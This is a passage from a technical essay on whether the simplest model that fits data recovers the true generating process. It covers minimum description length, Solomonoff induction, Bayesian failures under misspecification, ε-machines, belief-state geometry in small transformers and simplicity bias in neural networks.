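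This comparison favours the equation search, because the researchers drew the two main test equations from the search's own prior. They also tested an equation from outside the prior, but they leave open how well closed-form equations would do on data from a process without one. The networks were also very small. The result is good evidence that a model with the right form can beat a flexible one when the data are clean, but weaker evidence about neural networks in general.

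### What more data can do

The threshold grows without limit as N increases, so at any noise level, enough data makes the true law the shortest description. Statisticians call a selection method consistent if the probability that it picks the true model approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

This happens because a rival equation whose outputs differ from the law's needs extra length to encode the data, and that extra length grows in proportion to N. The length needed to state the law's constants grows only with ln N, and the length set by its prior stays fixed. A rival that consists of the law plus a useless extra term is harder to reject because it fits at least as well as the law. But fitting one useless constant to the noise shortens the encoding of the data by only about half a nat on average, whatever the value of N, while stating the constant adds ½ ln N, which is 2.3 nats for 100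 points and 4.6 for 10,000. So with enough data, the extra term makes the total description longer.

More data make it possible to recover the error-free function here, but only the prior can distinguish between equations that always give the same output, such as one with cos(x₁) and one with sin(x₁ + π/2).

The guarantee also depends on the true law being on a list of candidates, each of which the analyst can score. *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* argues that for many important problems about systems that change over time, no algorithm can succeed just by increasing one quantity, whether the amount of data, the model size or the simulation length.

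### Solomonoff's bound on prediction

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with all the candidates at once instead of selecting one. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the guarantee for this kind of prediction. Give each candidate i a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let μᵢ(x) be the probability that the candidate assigns to a sequence x. The combined predictor assigns

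$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w(i)\,\mu_i(x)$$

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) \;-\; \log_2 w(i)$$

A predictor's total loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability it assigns to the whole sequence. The combined predictor therefore loses at most −log₂ w(i) bits more than candidate i, however long the sequence is. Suppose the correct model of the copyist's table has a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Predicting the table entry by entry, the combined predictor then loses at most 200 bits more in total than a predictor that knew the rule and the error rate from the start. Over 12,769 entries, that is less than 0.02 bits per entry.

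This is a strong guarantee of predictive recovery, but the predictor can meet it without identifying the law. After each observation, a candidate's weight changes in proportion to the probability it gave that observation. If two programs always make the same predictions, the ratio of their weights therefore never changes, even if only one of them works like the source. The bound also limits the total loss but not when it occurs, so a predictor that has done well for a long time may still incur some of the 200 bits of loss.

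Supporters of Solomonoff's approach often present it as a justification of Occam's razor, because his weights favour short programs. Sterkenburg doubts that it justifies the razor, since the derivation above requires only that every candidate have some positive weight. Favouring short programs tightens the bound for sources that have short programs, but favouring any other group of candidates would tighten it for that group.

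No one can run the full method either, because it eventually learns to predict every computable sequence, and no computable predictor can do that. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence it never learns by always choosing a next digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Sterkenburg concludes that even the full method still needs an inductive bias, so the practical question is whether its assumptions suit the data.

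### When errors cluster

Two of these assumptions have done a lot of work so far: the true law is among the candidates, and the model of the noise is right. It would be natural to expect that if they are slightly wrong, the shortest description will be slightly wrong too. Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, proved that the result can be much worse. (MDL stands for minimum description length.)

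The task is to predict a label that is 0 or 1. One good classifier is wrong on 20% of cases, and each classifier in an infinite numbered list of bad ones is wrong on, say, 35%. Every bad classifier is right on the easy cases, which make up 30% of the total. On the hard cases, each bad classifier in effect guesses at random, independently of the others.

Suppose the learner has 10,000 cases, about 7,000 of them hard. The good classifier makes about 2,000 errors, and listing them takes about 7,200 bits. Among the first 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ bad classifiers, there is probably one that guessed all 7,000 hard cases correctly by luck. Identifying it takes about 7,000 bits and it has no errors to list, so its description is shorter, even though it will be wrong on 35% of new cases. Doubling the data doubles both lengths, so the learner picks a different lucky classifier, and more data never corrects the mistake.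 A full Bayesian average over the classifiers fails as well.

The code in this example treats errors as equally likely on every case, but the bad classifiers make all their errors on the hard cases. If the true process had been exactly the good classifier with evenly spread errors, an older theorem by Blackwell and Dubins would have guaranteed that the Bayesian method settles on it. In the version above, the good classifier isn't the best possible rule, because a rule combining it with the others would be better. But Grünwald and Langford also give a version in which the good classifier is the best possible rule and only the noise model is wrong, and the method still fails.

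The construction is artificial because it needs an unlimited supply of independent classifiers and a prior that declines slowly along the list. The researchers acknowledge that the effect shrinks when the prior declines faster. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) gives a second example that is closer to everyday statistics. The true function is y = 0. A coin toss decides whether each data point has a random x and a noisy y or lies exactly at (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials that assume the same amount of noise everywhere. They include the true function, so only the noise model is wrong.

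In the simulations, points lying exactly on the true line caused the Bayesian method to overfit, although one might expect them only to help. As the data grew, the method chose polynomials of higher and higher degree. Without these points, it worked very well.

This happens because a mixture of wrong curves can describe the data better than the best single curve, an effect Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. Curves that all pass near the origin and spread out elsewhere give narrow predictions at x = 0 and wide ones away from it. Together they imitate the uneven noise, which no single candidate can do. The mixture does give a shorter description, which benefits a forecaster who cares only about the probability of each reading, but the average of the curves is a poor estimate of the true function. The researchers note that it remains to be seen how often hypercompression happens in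 real data.

### Repairs

One repair is to stop minimising description length. Grünwald and Langford show that a learner can instead minimise an upper bound on the future error rate:

$$\hat e(c) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)} + \ln m}{2m}}$$

Here ê(c) is the classifier's error rate on the data, P(c) is its prior probability, and m is the number of cases. In the example, the lucky classifier has no training errors but a penalty of about 0.49. If the good classifier takes one bit to state, its total is about 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, so the method chooses it. As the data grow, the method's error rate approaches the best among the candidates, whatever process produced the data. The method still favors simple classifiers, but it weighs simplicity against errors at a different rate.

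Grünwald and van Ommen keep the Bayesian method and reduce the influence of the data:

$$p(\theta \mid D, \eta) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}\, p(\theta)$$

The exponent η is the learning rate. A value of 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and at 0 the learner ignores the data. In coding terms, η multiplies the length of the data part but not the model part. With η = 0.5, the good classifier's 7,200 bits of errors count as 3,600, so it beats the lucky classifier, which has 7,000.

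Their Safe Bayesian method chooses η from the data. For each value of η, it goes through the readings in order and measures how well single models, drawn at random from the current posterior (the updated probabilities of the models), predict the next one. Because the test uses single models, a mixture gets no credit for predictions that none of its members can make. In the polynomial example, the method chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well, and when the noise model was correct, it did hardly worse than ordinary Bayes. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several later repairs, including coarsening, which requires only that the model's data come close to the observed data.

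Another approach is to learn the noise model together with the law. *A Likelihood-Based Framework for Simultaneously Learning Both Noise and Growth Dynamics* does this for simulated populations whose measurement noise changes with population size, and reports recovering both the growth law and how the noise varies accurately. This addresses the cause of the problem, at least when the analyst knows roughly what the noise could depend on.

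These repairs all deal with errors whose size or frequency the analyst has misjudged. None can remove an error that shifts the average reading, because a law with a biased readout gives the same data as a slightly different law with an unbiased one. A clause in the rule describing the copyist's habit at multiples of ten might take 50 bits and save about 10 bits on each affected entry. The clause is therefore worth including after about fifty entries, five of them affected, and more copies by the same copyist only strengthen the case for it.

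## Why the smallest predictor can differ from the process it predicts

The smallest model that predicts perfectly can differ from the process that generated the data, even with unlimited data, a correct noise model and a list of candidates that includes the true process. This is because generating a sequence and predicting it are different tasks. A generator is always in one definite hidden state, and needs only that state to produce the next symbol. A predictor has only the record of past symbols, and must infer from it which state the generator is probably in. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) compares this to a mouse running from a fox. The mouse generates a path that the fox has to predict, and some paths may take less memory to generate than to predict.

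### Two states that take infinitely many to predict

*Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes* (Marzen and Crutchfield, 2014) describes the Simple Nonunifilar Source, which has two hidden states, A and B, and emits a 0 or a 1 at each step. From A, it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. A source is unifilar if its current state and the symbol it emits always determine its next state. This one isn't, because a 1 emitted from A can lead to either state.

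After a 0, an observer knows that the source is in A. Each 1 that follows makes this less certain. The probability that the source emits n ones and is still in A is 1/2ⁿ, because it must choose to stay every time. To end up in B, it must have moved there at one of the n steps, and each of these n paths also has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. B is therefore n times as probable as A:

$$\Pr(B \mid 0 \text{ followed by } n \text{ ones}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

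The source emits a 0 only from B, and then only half the time, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)). This probability is zero straight after a 0, then rises through 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on towards 1/2. These values are all different, so a perfect predictor needs a separate state for each n, and therefore infinitely many states, even though the source has only two.

The predictor has infinitely many states, but it is simple when measured by program length. Its program adds 1 to a counter after each 1, resets the counter after a 0, and calculates a fraction. Nothing in the program moves at random between two states.

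An analyst wouldn't find the full predictor from a finite record either. The count reaches ten or more only about 0.6% of the time, so a predictor that stops counting at ten is almost perfect. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) describes an attempt to learn about this source using predictive machines with one to five states. The paper notes that none of them can have the correct structure, because it has infinitely many states.

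### Causal states and the ε-machine

Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield helped to develop, gives a general way to construct the smallest predictor. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$x \sim x' \iff \Pr(\text{future} \mid x) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid x')$$

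Each group is a causal state. For the two-state source, the causal states are "no ones since the last 0", "one 1 since the last 0" and so on. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the ε-machine. Its statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal state, which measures in bits how much the predictor has to remember about the past on average:

$$C_\mu = -\sum_{\sigma} P(\sigma) \log_2 P(\sigma)$$

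Here P(σ) is the fraction of time the process spends in causal state σ. For the two-state source, the sum is about 2.7 bits. It is finite, even though there are infinitely many causal states, because long runs of ones are rare. The generator spends half its time in A and half in B, so the entropy of its state is only 1 bit.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that no way of grouping pasts predicts better than the causal states. Any grouping that predicts equally well has at least as much entropy, and one with the same entropy is the same grouping, except for pasts with zero probability. The causal states are minimal because a group that mixed pasts from two of them would average two different forecasts and predict less well. Each group in an equally good grouping must therefore fit inside a single causal state. Those groups then determine the causal states, and a quantity can't have more entropy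 than whatever determines it. This is the sense in which *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls the ε-machine an exact solution to the problem of minimal optimal prediction.

However, the theorem only compares ways of grouping pasts. The two-state generator isn't one of these, because after a run of ones even the entire past doesn't determine whether the source is in A or B. So the theorem allows a smaller generator, and it doesn't imply that the source works like the ε-machine.

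The smallest predictor sometimes does match the process that generated the data. *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) proves that a finite generator is the ε-machine of its own output if it is unifilar and no two of its states give the same probabilities for the future. If a source is known to be of this kind, finding its smallest predictor recovers the hidden states. But *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that nonunifilar generators typically have infinitely many causal states, so the two-state source is not a rare exception.

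The word "causal" is also stronger than the definition supports. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use it in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another with some probability. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only if the system is fully observed. A hidden process is not fully observed, so it lacks this guarantee.

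### Smallest in which sense?

For the two-state source, the generator looks smaller by every measure, but "smallest" can be ambiguous even among generators. For example, if each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s differs from the one before with a probability of 0.45, the sequence is almost a series of fair coin tosses. The ε-machine still has to remember the last symbol, which takes a full bit, even though that symbol hardly affects the next one.

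Löhr and Ay proposed a generator with three states for such sequences. At this setting, it spends 90% of its time in a state that emits a fair random bit, 5% in one that always emits a 0, and 5% in one that always emits a 1. It has more states than the ε-machine but less entropy, because it spends most of its time in one state. Ruebeck and colleagues then found the generator with the least entropy of all, which has two states. One emits a 0 with probability 0.55, and the other, which the generator occupies about 9% of the time, always emits a 1. The entropies below follow from their formulas.

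| Model of the same sequence | States | Entropy of the state, bits |
|---|---|---|
| ε-machine | 2 | 1 |
| Löhr and Ay's generator | 3 | 0.57 |
| Ruebeck and colleagues' generator | 2 | 0.44 |

The generators save memory because their states contain information about the future that the record lacks. When the two-state generator enters the state that always emits a 1, the next symbol is already settled, but an observer can't tell. Ruebeck and colleagues conclude that, when choosing models from data, a penalty on entropy will never favour the ε-machine over the minimal generator, while a penalty on the number of states might. An analyst's choice of penalty can therefore determine which kind of model is selected from the same data.

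According to *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017), generators with the least entropy and generators with the fewest states are different in general. Some physical systems are minimal by neither measure because they have a lot of redundant machinery.

A small generator doesn't make prediction simpler, though. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) explains that forecasting with a nonunifilar model requires keeping track of a probability distribution over its states. For the two-state source, the fraction n/(n + 1) specifies this distribution, so even a forecaster who knows the true generator needs the same infinite set of values as the ε-machine.

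### Beliefs inside a transformer

If good prediction requires a distribution over hidden states, a neural network that predicts well might contain one. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, mainly with a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075, so the letters are a noisy readout of the state.

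A belief state is the probability that an ideal observer assigns to each hidden state after seeing the letters so far. Bayes' rule updates it with each new letter:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here η lists the probabilities before letter x arrives, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table with the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An observer who starts with no information assigns 85% to the first state after seeing an A, and 97% after a second A. If a B follows, the first state drops to 54% and the second rises to 42%, since the B might be a real change or a misprint.

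Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible strings of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. This gave Shai and colleagues an unusually specific shape to look for. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter, without ever showing it the hidden states. They then recorded its residual stream, the list of 64 numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. Finally, they used linear regression to find the best map from these numbers, a, to the ideal beliefs, b:

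$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The regression found a plane in the activations that reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.02 in a triangle with sides about 1.4 long.

Since a regression with 64 inputs might be able to produce almost any shape, the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved. When they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs to pair each input with the wrong point of the same fractal, the regression sent every input to the centre of the triangle. So the fractal was a property of the trained network and didn't come from the regression.

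Results on Mess3 alone can't show that the network represents anything beyond its next prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) computes next-token probabilities by multiplying beliefs by a fixed matrix. For Mess3, this matrix only shrinks the triangle of possible beliefs by about a third, so the next-token probabilities form the same fractal as the beliefs.

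Another process in the 2024 experiments, Random–Random–XOR (RRXOR), repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but an observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. RRXOR has 36 distinct belief states, and many of them give the same next-bit prediction.

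The transformer represented beliefs differently even when they gave the same next-bit prediction. Distances between its representations matched distances between the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. No single layer represented the full geometry, which appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations from all the layers. The extra information is useful even to a network that predicts only one bit at a time, because it will affect a later prediction.

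These systems were small, with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. An exact belief state for natural language would have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form. A network also doesn't have to represent beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without doing so.

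### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule works step by step, with each belief computed from the previous one. A transformer's attention heads, the parts that bring in information from earlier positions, instead read all those positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 deal with this. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each letter:

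$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\right]$$

S_d is the hidden state at the current position d, and Z_s is the letter at position s. The correction for an A three places back is the same whatever the other letters are. An exact observer's correction depends on the other letters. In the example above, the first A raised the probability of the first state by 52 percentage points, but the second A raised it by only 12 because the observer already expected another A.

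Attention therefore produces points that form a different fractal from the ideal one. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, stretches and compresses this fractal until it closely matches the ideal beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues observed this transformation but didn't fully describe it mathematically.

The theory also predicts how quickly old letters lose influence. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, the weight of a letter n places back should be proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, and the trained attention patterns closely followed this. When x is greater than 1/3, the source is less likely to stay in its current state than to move to any given one of the others. A letter is then evidence for its state if it is an even number of places back and against it if the number is odd, so the weights should alternate in sign. Attention weights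 can't be negative, so one head shouldn't be enough. Networks with a single head performed worse in these cases, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The two heads supplied the positive and negative corrections.

This is stronger evidence about mechanism than the fractal alone, because the theory predicted a specific failure and what would fix it. The evidence covers small networks and one family of sources, and the attention formula fits best when the letters are only moderately informative about the states.

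### Has the network recovered the process?

There is a good case that the network has recovered the process, since its activations contain probability distributions over the true hidden states. Those states were not in its training data, the fractal is too intricate to match by accident, and on RRXOR the network retains more information than it needs to predict the next symbol.

But another possibility is that the network has recovered a procedure for inference, and that any generator with the same output statistics would have the same effect on it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many hidden Markov models (sources with hidden states, like those above) can generate the same process, but they expect the network's geometry to correspond to a minimal one.

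Even a minimal generator needn't be unique, as a calculation with Mess3 shows. Shrinking the triangle of beliefs by 10% towards its centre leaves every point a valid set of three probabilities, and one can rewrite the tables T⁽ˣ⁾ to update the shrunken beliefs exactly. The entries in the new tables are all still positive, so the tables define another generator with three states. It produces every string of letters with exactly the same probability as Mess3, but from its first state the next letter is an A with a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.77 in Mess3.

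No amount of training data could provide evidence for one generator over the other. The linear readout can't distinguish them either, because one set of beliefs is a linear function of the other, and the regression would fit both equally well. The regression recovers Mess3's own states because the researchers used beliefs about those states as its target.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, provide more evidence for the inference reading. They trained transformers and recurrent networks on sequences that a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. The trained networks' activations matched the geometry of beliefs about the qubit, while those of networks with random weights fitted it poorly. For another process, which no finite quantum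 system can generate, the activations matched a still more general mathematical model. Riechers and colleagues conclude that networks use whichever of these models has the fewest dimensions.

The geometry of a qubit in a network is a compact way of organising predictions. It is no sign that a qubit produced the data, because an ordinary computer can produce the same sequences by calculating the probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) likewise ties belief geometry to the correlations in the sequence data, which are the same for every process that generates those sequences.

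I think the inference reading is closer to the truth. These networks achieve predictive recovery and, in a limited sense, state recovery, because one can read off beliefs about the hidden states after choosing a generator. They don't achieve mechanism recovery. Mess3 moves at random from one state to another, whereas the network adds up corrections and reshapes the result. Even accurate beliefs needn't come from the right update rule, just as the neuron models in the introduction encoded a gate well but implied the wrong rates of change. Shai and colleagues say they didn't directly test whether their network carries out Bayesian updating. A linear readout shows only that the information is present, so it can't settle the question.

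Outside knowledge can narrow the choice of generator. In Mess3, each letter depends only on the state the source has just entered, while in the alternative generator it also depends on the state the source has just left. An analyst who knows that the letters are misprints of the current state can therefore rule out the alternative. Someone who could set the source's hidden state could also distinguish the two generators by putting the source in its first state many times and counting how often the next letter is an A.

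## What neural networks treat as simple, and whether simple means true

Premise 3 of the optimistic argument was that the learner prefers models that are simple by the same measure as the generating process. The equation searches met this condition because the analysts chose a code and penalised length. Ordinary neural network training has no such penalty. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training data, and most networks have enough weights to fit the data in a vast number of ways. Any preference for simple functions must therefore come from how the weights determine the function, or from the path training takes.

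### From random weights to functions

Different weight settings can compute the same function, and some functions have many more such settings than others. Even a single unit with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows this. Suppose it outputs 1 when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and that b, w₁ and w₂ are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The unit then outputs 0 for every input with probability 13/48, or 27%, and outputs 1 for every input just as often. It computes "x₁ and x₂" with probability only 1/48, because b must be negative and the two weights must outweigh it together but not individually. If all 16 yes-or-no functions of two inputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 6%.

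In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled a larger network in the same way. It had seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers. A function of seven binary inputs gives a 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸). The network can compute nearly all of them. When the researchers picked 1,000 at random, they were able to train the network to reproduce every one exactly.

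They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which function each setting computed. Some functions came up many times, and these were mostly simple. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice in a sample of this size. They measured complexity by writing each function as a string of 128 bits and applying a Lempel–Ziv measure, which counts how many new patterns appear as one reads through the string. Other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave the same correlation between simplicity and frequency.

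The results fit a bound that earlier work had tested on many other kinds of input-output map:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

P(f) is the fraction of random weight settings that compute the function f, $\tilde K(f)$ is its measured complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The maximum probability of a function therefore falls exponentially as its complexity rises. The bound is modeled on a theorem about random programs, but Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous for short strings and practical complexity measures. It is also only an upper limit, so a simple function can still have a low probability. For example, the single unit above can't compute "exactly one of x₁ and x₂", although this takes only a few words to state.

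### Weakening the bias

Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained the network on half of the 128 cases and tested it on the rest. The network made far fewer errors than a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training cases, except when the target function was close to the maximum complexity. The simplicity bias may have caused this difference, but so may some other property of the network.

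To find out, one has to change the bias and see what happens. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, using ten-layer networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function. If the random weights are large enough, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network's functions become more irregular. They raised the standard deviation of the weights, σ, from 1 to 8, which weakened the simplicity bias. The same change hardly affected networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

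They trained both versions until each fitted 64 cases exactly, starting from 1,000 different random settings for each target. On simple targets, the version with the weaker bias made many more errors on the other 64 cases. It usually settled on functions more complex than the target, while the version with σ = 1 usually settled on simpler ones. The gap between the versions narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

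Even the weaker bias, at σ = 8, made the simplest functions roughly 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. That wasn't enough, because the number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity. If there are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K and each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and simple and complex functions come up about equally often overall. If the probability instead falls half as fast, in proportion to 2^(−K/2), the complex functions dominate. There are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20, and each is only 2⁴⁰ times less likely, so as a group they are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as probable. With σ = 1, Mingard and colleagues found that the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly constant, as in the first case.

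In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the training data. All of them did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the error of the learner that picks at random rose steadily, while the error of the strongly biased network hardly changed, because it rarely produced complex functions even when they were allowed.

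These experiments are good evidence that the bias matters, although larger weights may also change other things about a tanh network. They also show that the bias doesn't help on every target. By the no free lunch theorem, the two networks and the random learner would do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets.

### Does training follow the same odds?

Random sampling is not how anyone trains a network, so the prior could be irrelevant to what gradient descent finds. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two directly. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step.) If S is the training set, Bayes' rule gives

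$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

for every function f that matches all the training labels, and zero for every other function. P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that match. In other words, this is the distribution one would get by drawing weights at random and keeping only the networks that fit.

The researchers then trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each set-up, stopping each one when it first fitted the training data perfectly. They identified a function by the labels it gave to a fixed set of test examples, and counted how often training produced each one. The tasks included sorting handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and film reviews into two classes. Drawing weights at random until a network fits would take far too long, so they estimated P_B with Gaussian processes, a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

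The frequencies from training correlated closely with the Bayesian probabilities, P_B, for several kinds of network and several variants of gradient descent. This is impressive because P_B varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the weight-to-function map is the main source of the bias, and gradient descent a lesser one. Batch size and the choice of optimiser made smaller differences. The comparison depends on the Gaussian process estimates and on stopping training early, so it provides little evidence about networks that train for a long time after fitting the data.

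Gradient descent is much faster than drawing weights at random. In the 2018 experiments, the number of training steps grew roughly in proportion to the target's complexity, whereas random drawing would have needed exponentially more attempts. The two methods still seem to reach similar functions in similar proportions.

If the copyist's table contains errors, the rule of addition does not match every training label, so its P_B is zero. The simplicity bias then applies only among functions that reproduce the errors. The next section discusses whether such a function still contains the rule.

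### The size of the weights

Most training procedures for large networks also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the data push it back. This favours networks with a small norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. Small weights don't obviously have anything to do with short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that under certain conditions they do:

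$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f}\ \sum_i \left|\frac{\theta_i}{\delta}\right|^p \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

The left-hand side is the smallest sum of |θᵢ/δ|ᵖ over all networks that compute f exactly, where θᵢ are the weights and δ is the gap between neighbouring weight values, so the smallest nonzero weight counts as 1. For p = 2, this sum is the quantity that standard weight decay reduces, apart from a constant factor. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

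The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network can be written as a program by listing its nonzero weights. If there are k of them, each needs roughly log₂ k bits for its position, plus a few bits for its value, so a small norm implies a short program. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large, mostly empty table. Each of these weights can carry roughly log₂ K bits because it could be in any of many positions. The rest of the network reads the program from the table and runs it. The logarithm in the formula comes entirely from these positions.

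Several conditions limit what the theorem implies about networks in use:

- The network must be looped, meaning that it applies the same layers over and over with a growing memory, so that it can run any program. A standard network with a fixed number of layers can't.
- Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed δ, up to a fixed maximum size. Weights with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information.
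- The function must give an output for every input, and the equivalence holds only in the limit of infinitely complex functions.
- The theorem is about the smallest norm that exists. It doesn't show that gradient descent with weight decay finds it.

The third condition is more restrictive than it looks. For a program of about a million bits, K/log₂ K is roughly 52,000, but the table in Musat's proof would need about 390,000 nonzero weights to store the program. A better construction might need fewer. Even so, the theorem gives no usable number for a program as short as the 200-bit rule for addition, because the weights that run the program could easily outnumber those that store it.

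For networks without a loop, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the weight norm to circuit size. Ranking functions by circuit size instead of program length changes their order considerably, because a short program with a long loop can require an enormous circuit.

The theorem doesn't carry over to the random-weights prior either. Musat considers looped networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the limit, either almost none of these networks have a small norm or almost all never produce an output. So the norm that weight decay minimises and the probability that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured capture different kinds of simplicity, even if both often favour the same functions.

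### Flat directions in the loss

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity by how precisely one has to set the weights. It applies to models in which many different weights give the same predictions, as in neural networks. Let K(w) now stand for the excess loss, the amount by which the loss at weights w exceeds the minimum. The volume of weights with an excess loss of at most ε shrinks as ε does, according to the law

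$$\text{Vol}\{w : K(w) \le \varepsilon\} \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A smaller λ means more of the weight space is nearly as good as the best point.

If a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the correct output is always zero, its loss is w₁²w₂², apart from a constant. This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best solutions form two crossing lines. An ordinary loss of w₁² + w₂² is zero only at a single point. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, simple geometry gives the share of that square where each loss is at most 0.0001.

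| Loss | Where the loss is zero | Share of the square with loss at most 0.0001 | Bits needed to specify that region | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | One point | 0.008% | 13.6 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | Two crossing lines | 5.6% | 4.2 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the region where |w₁w₂| is at most √ε covers a fraction √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) of the square, so λ is 1/2 and the logarithm gives a multiplicity of 2. Each ordinary parameter contributes 1/2 to λ, so two of them give 1. By this measure, the degenerate loss has two parameters but is about as complex as a model with one, or slightly simpler.

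Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this volume law to extend two-part codes to neural networks. Their code gives a shorter description to a model that occupies more of the weight space. For n independent data points from a source that the network can represent exactly, its total length exceeds that of a code based on the true probabilities by

$$R_n = \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

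The logarithm appears because specifying a region of volume ε^λ takes a description of length about λ log(1/ε), and n data points justify a tolerance ε of about 1/n. The description length is therefore about λ log n. For an ordinary model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the penalty of ½ ln n per constant in the equation searches. Neural networks have a smaller λ than this, so their weight count can greatly overstate their complexity.

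Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ tracks practical compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved at different stages of training, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated λ for each copy by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose. To measure compressibility, they rounded the weights to increasingly coarse grids and recorded the fewest grid levels that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less.

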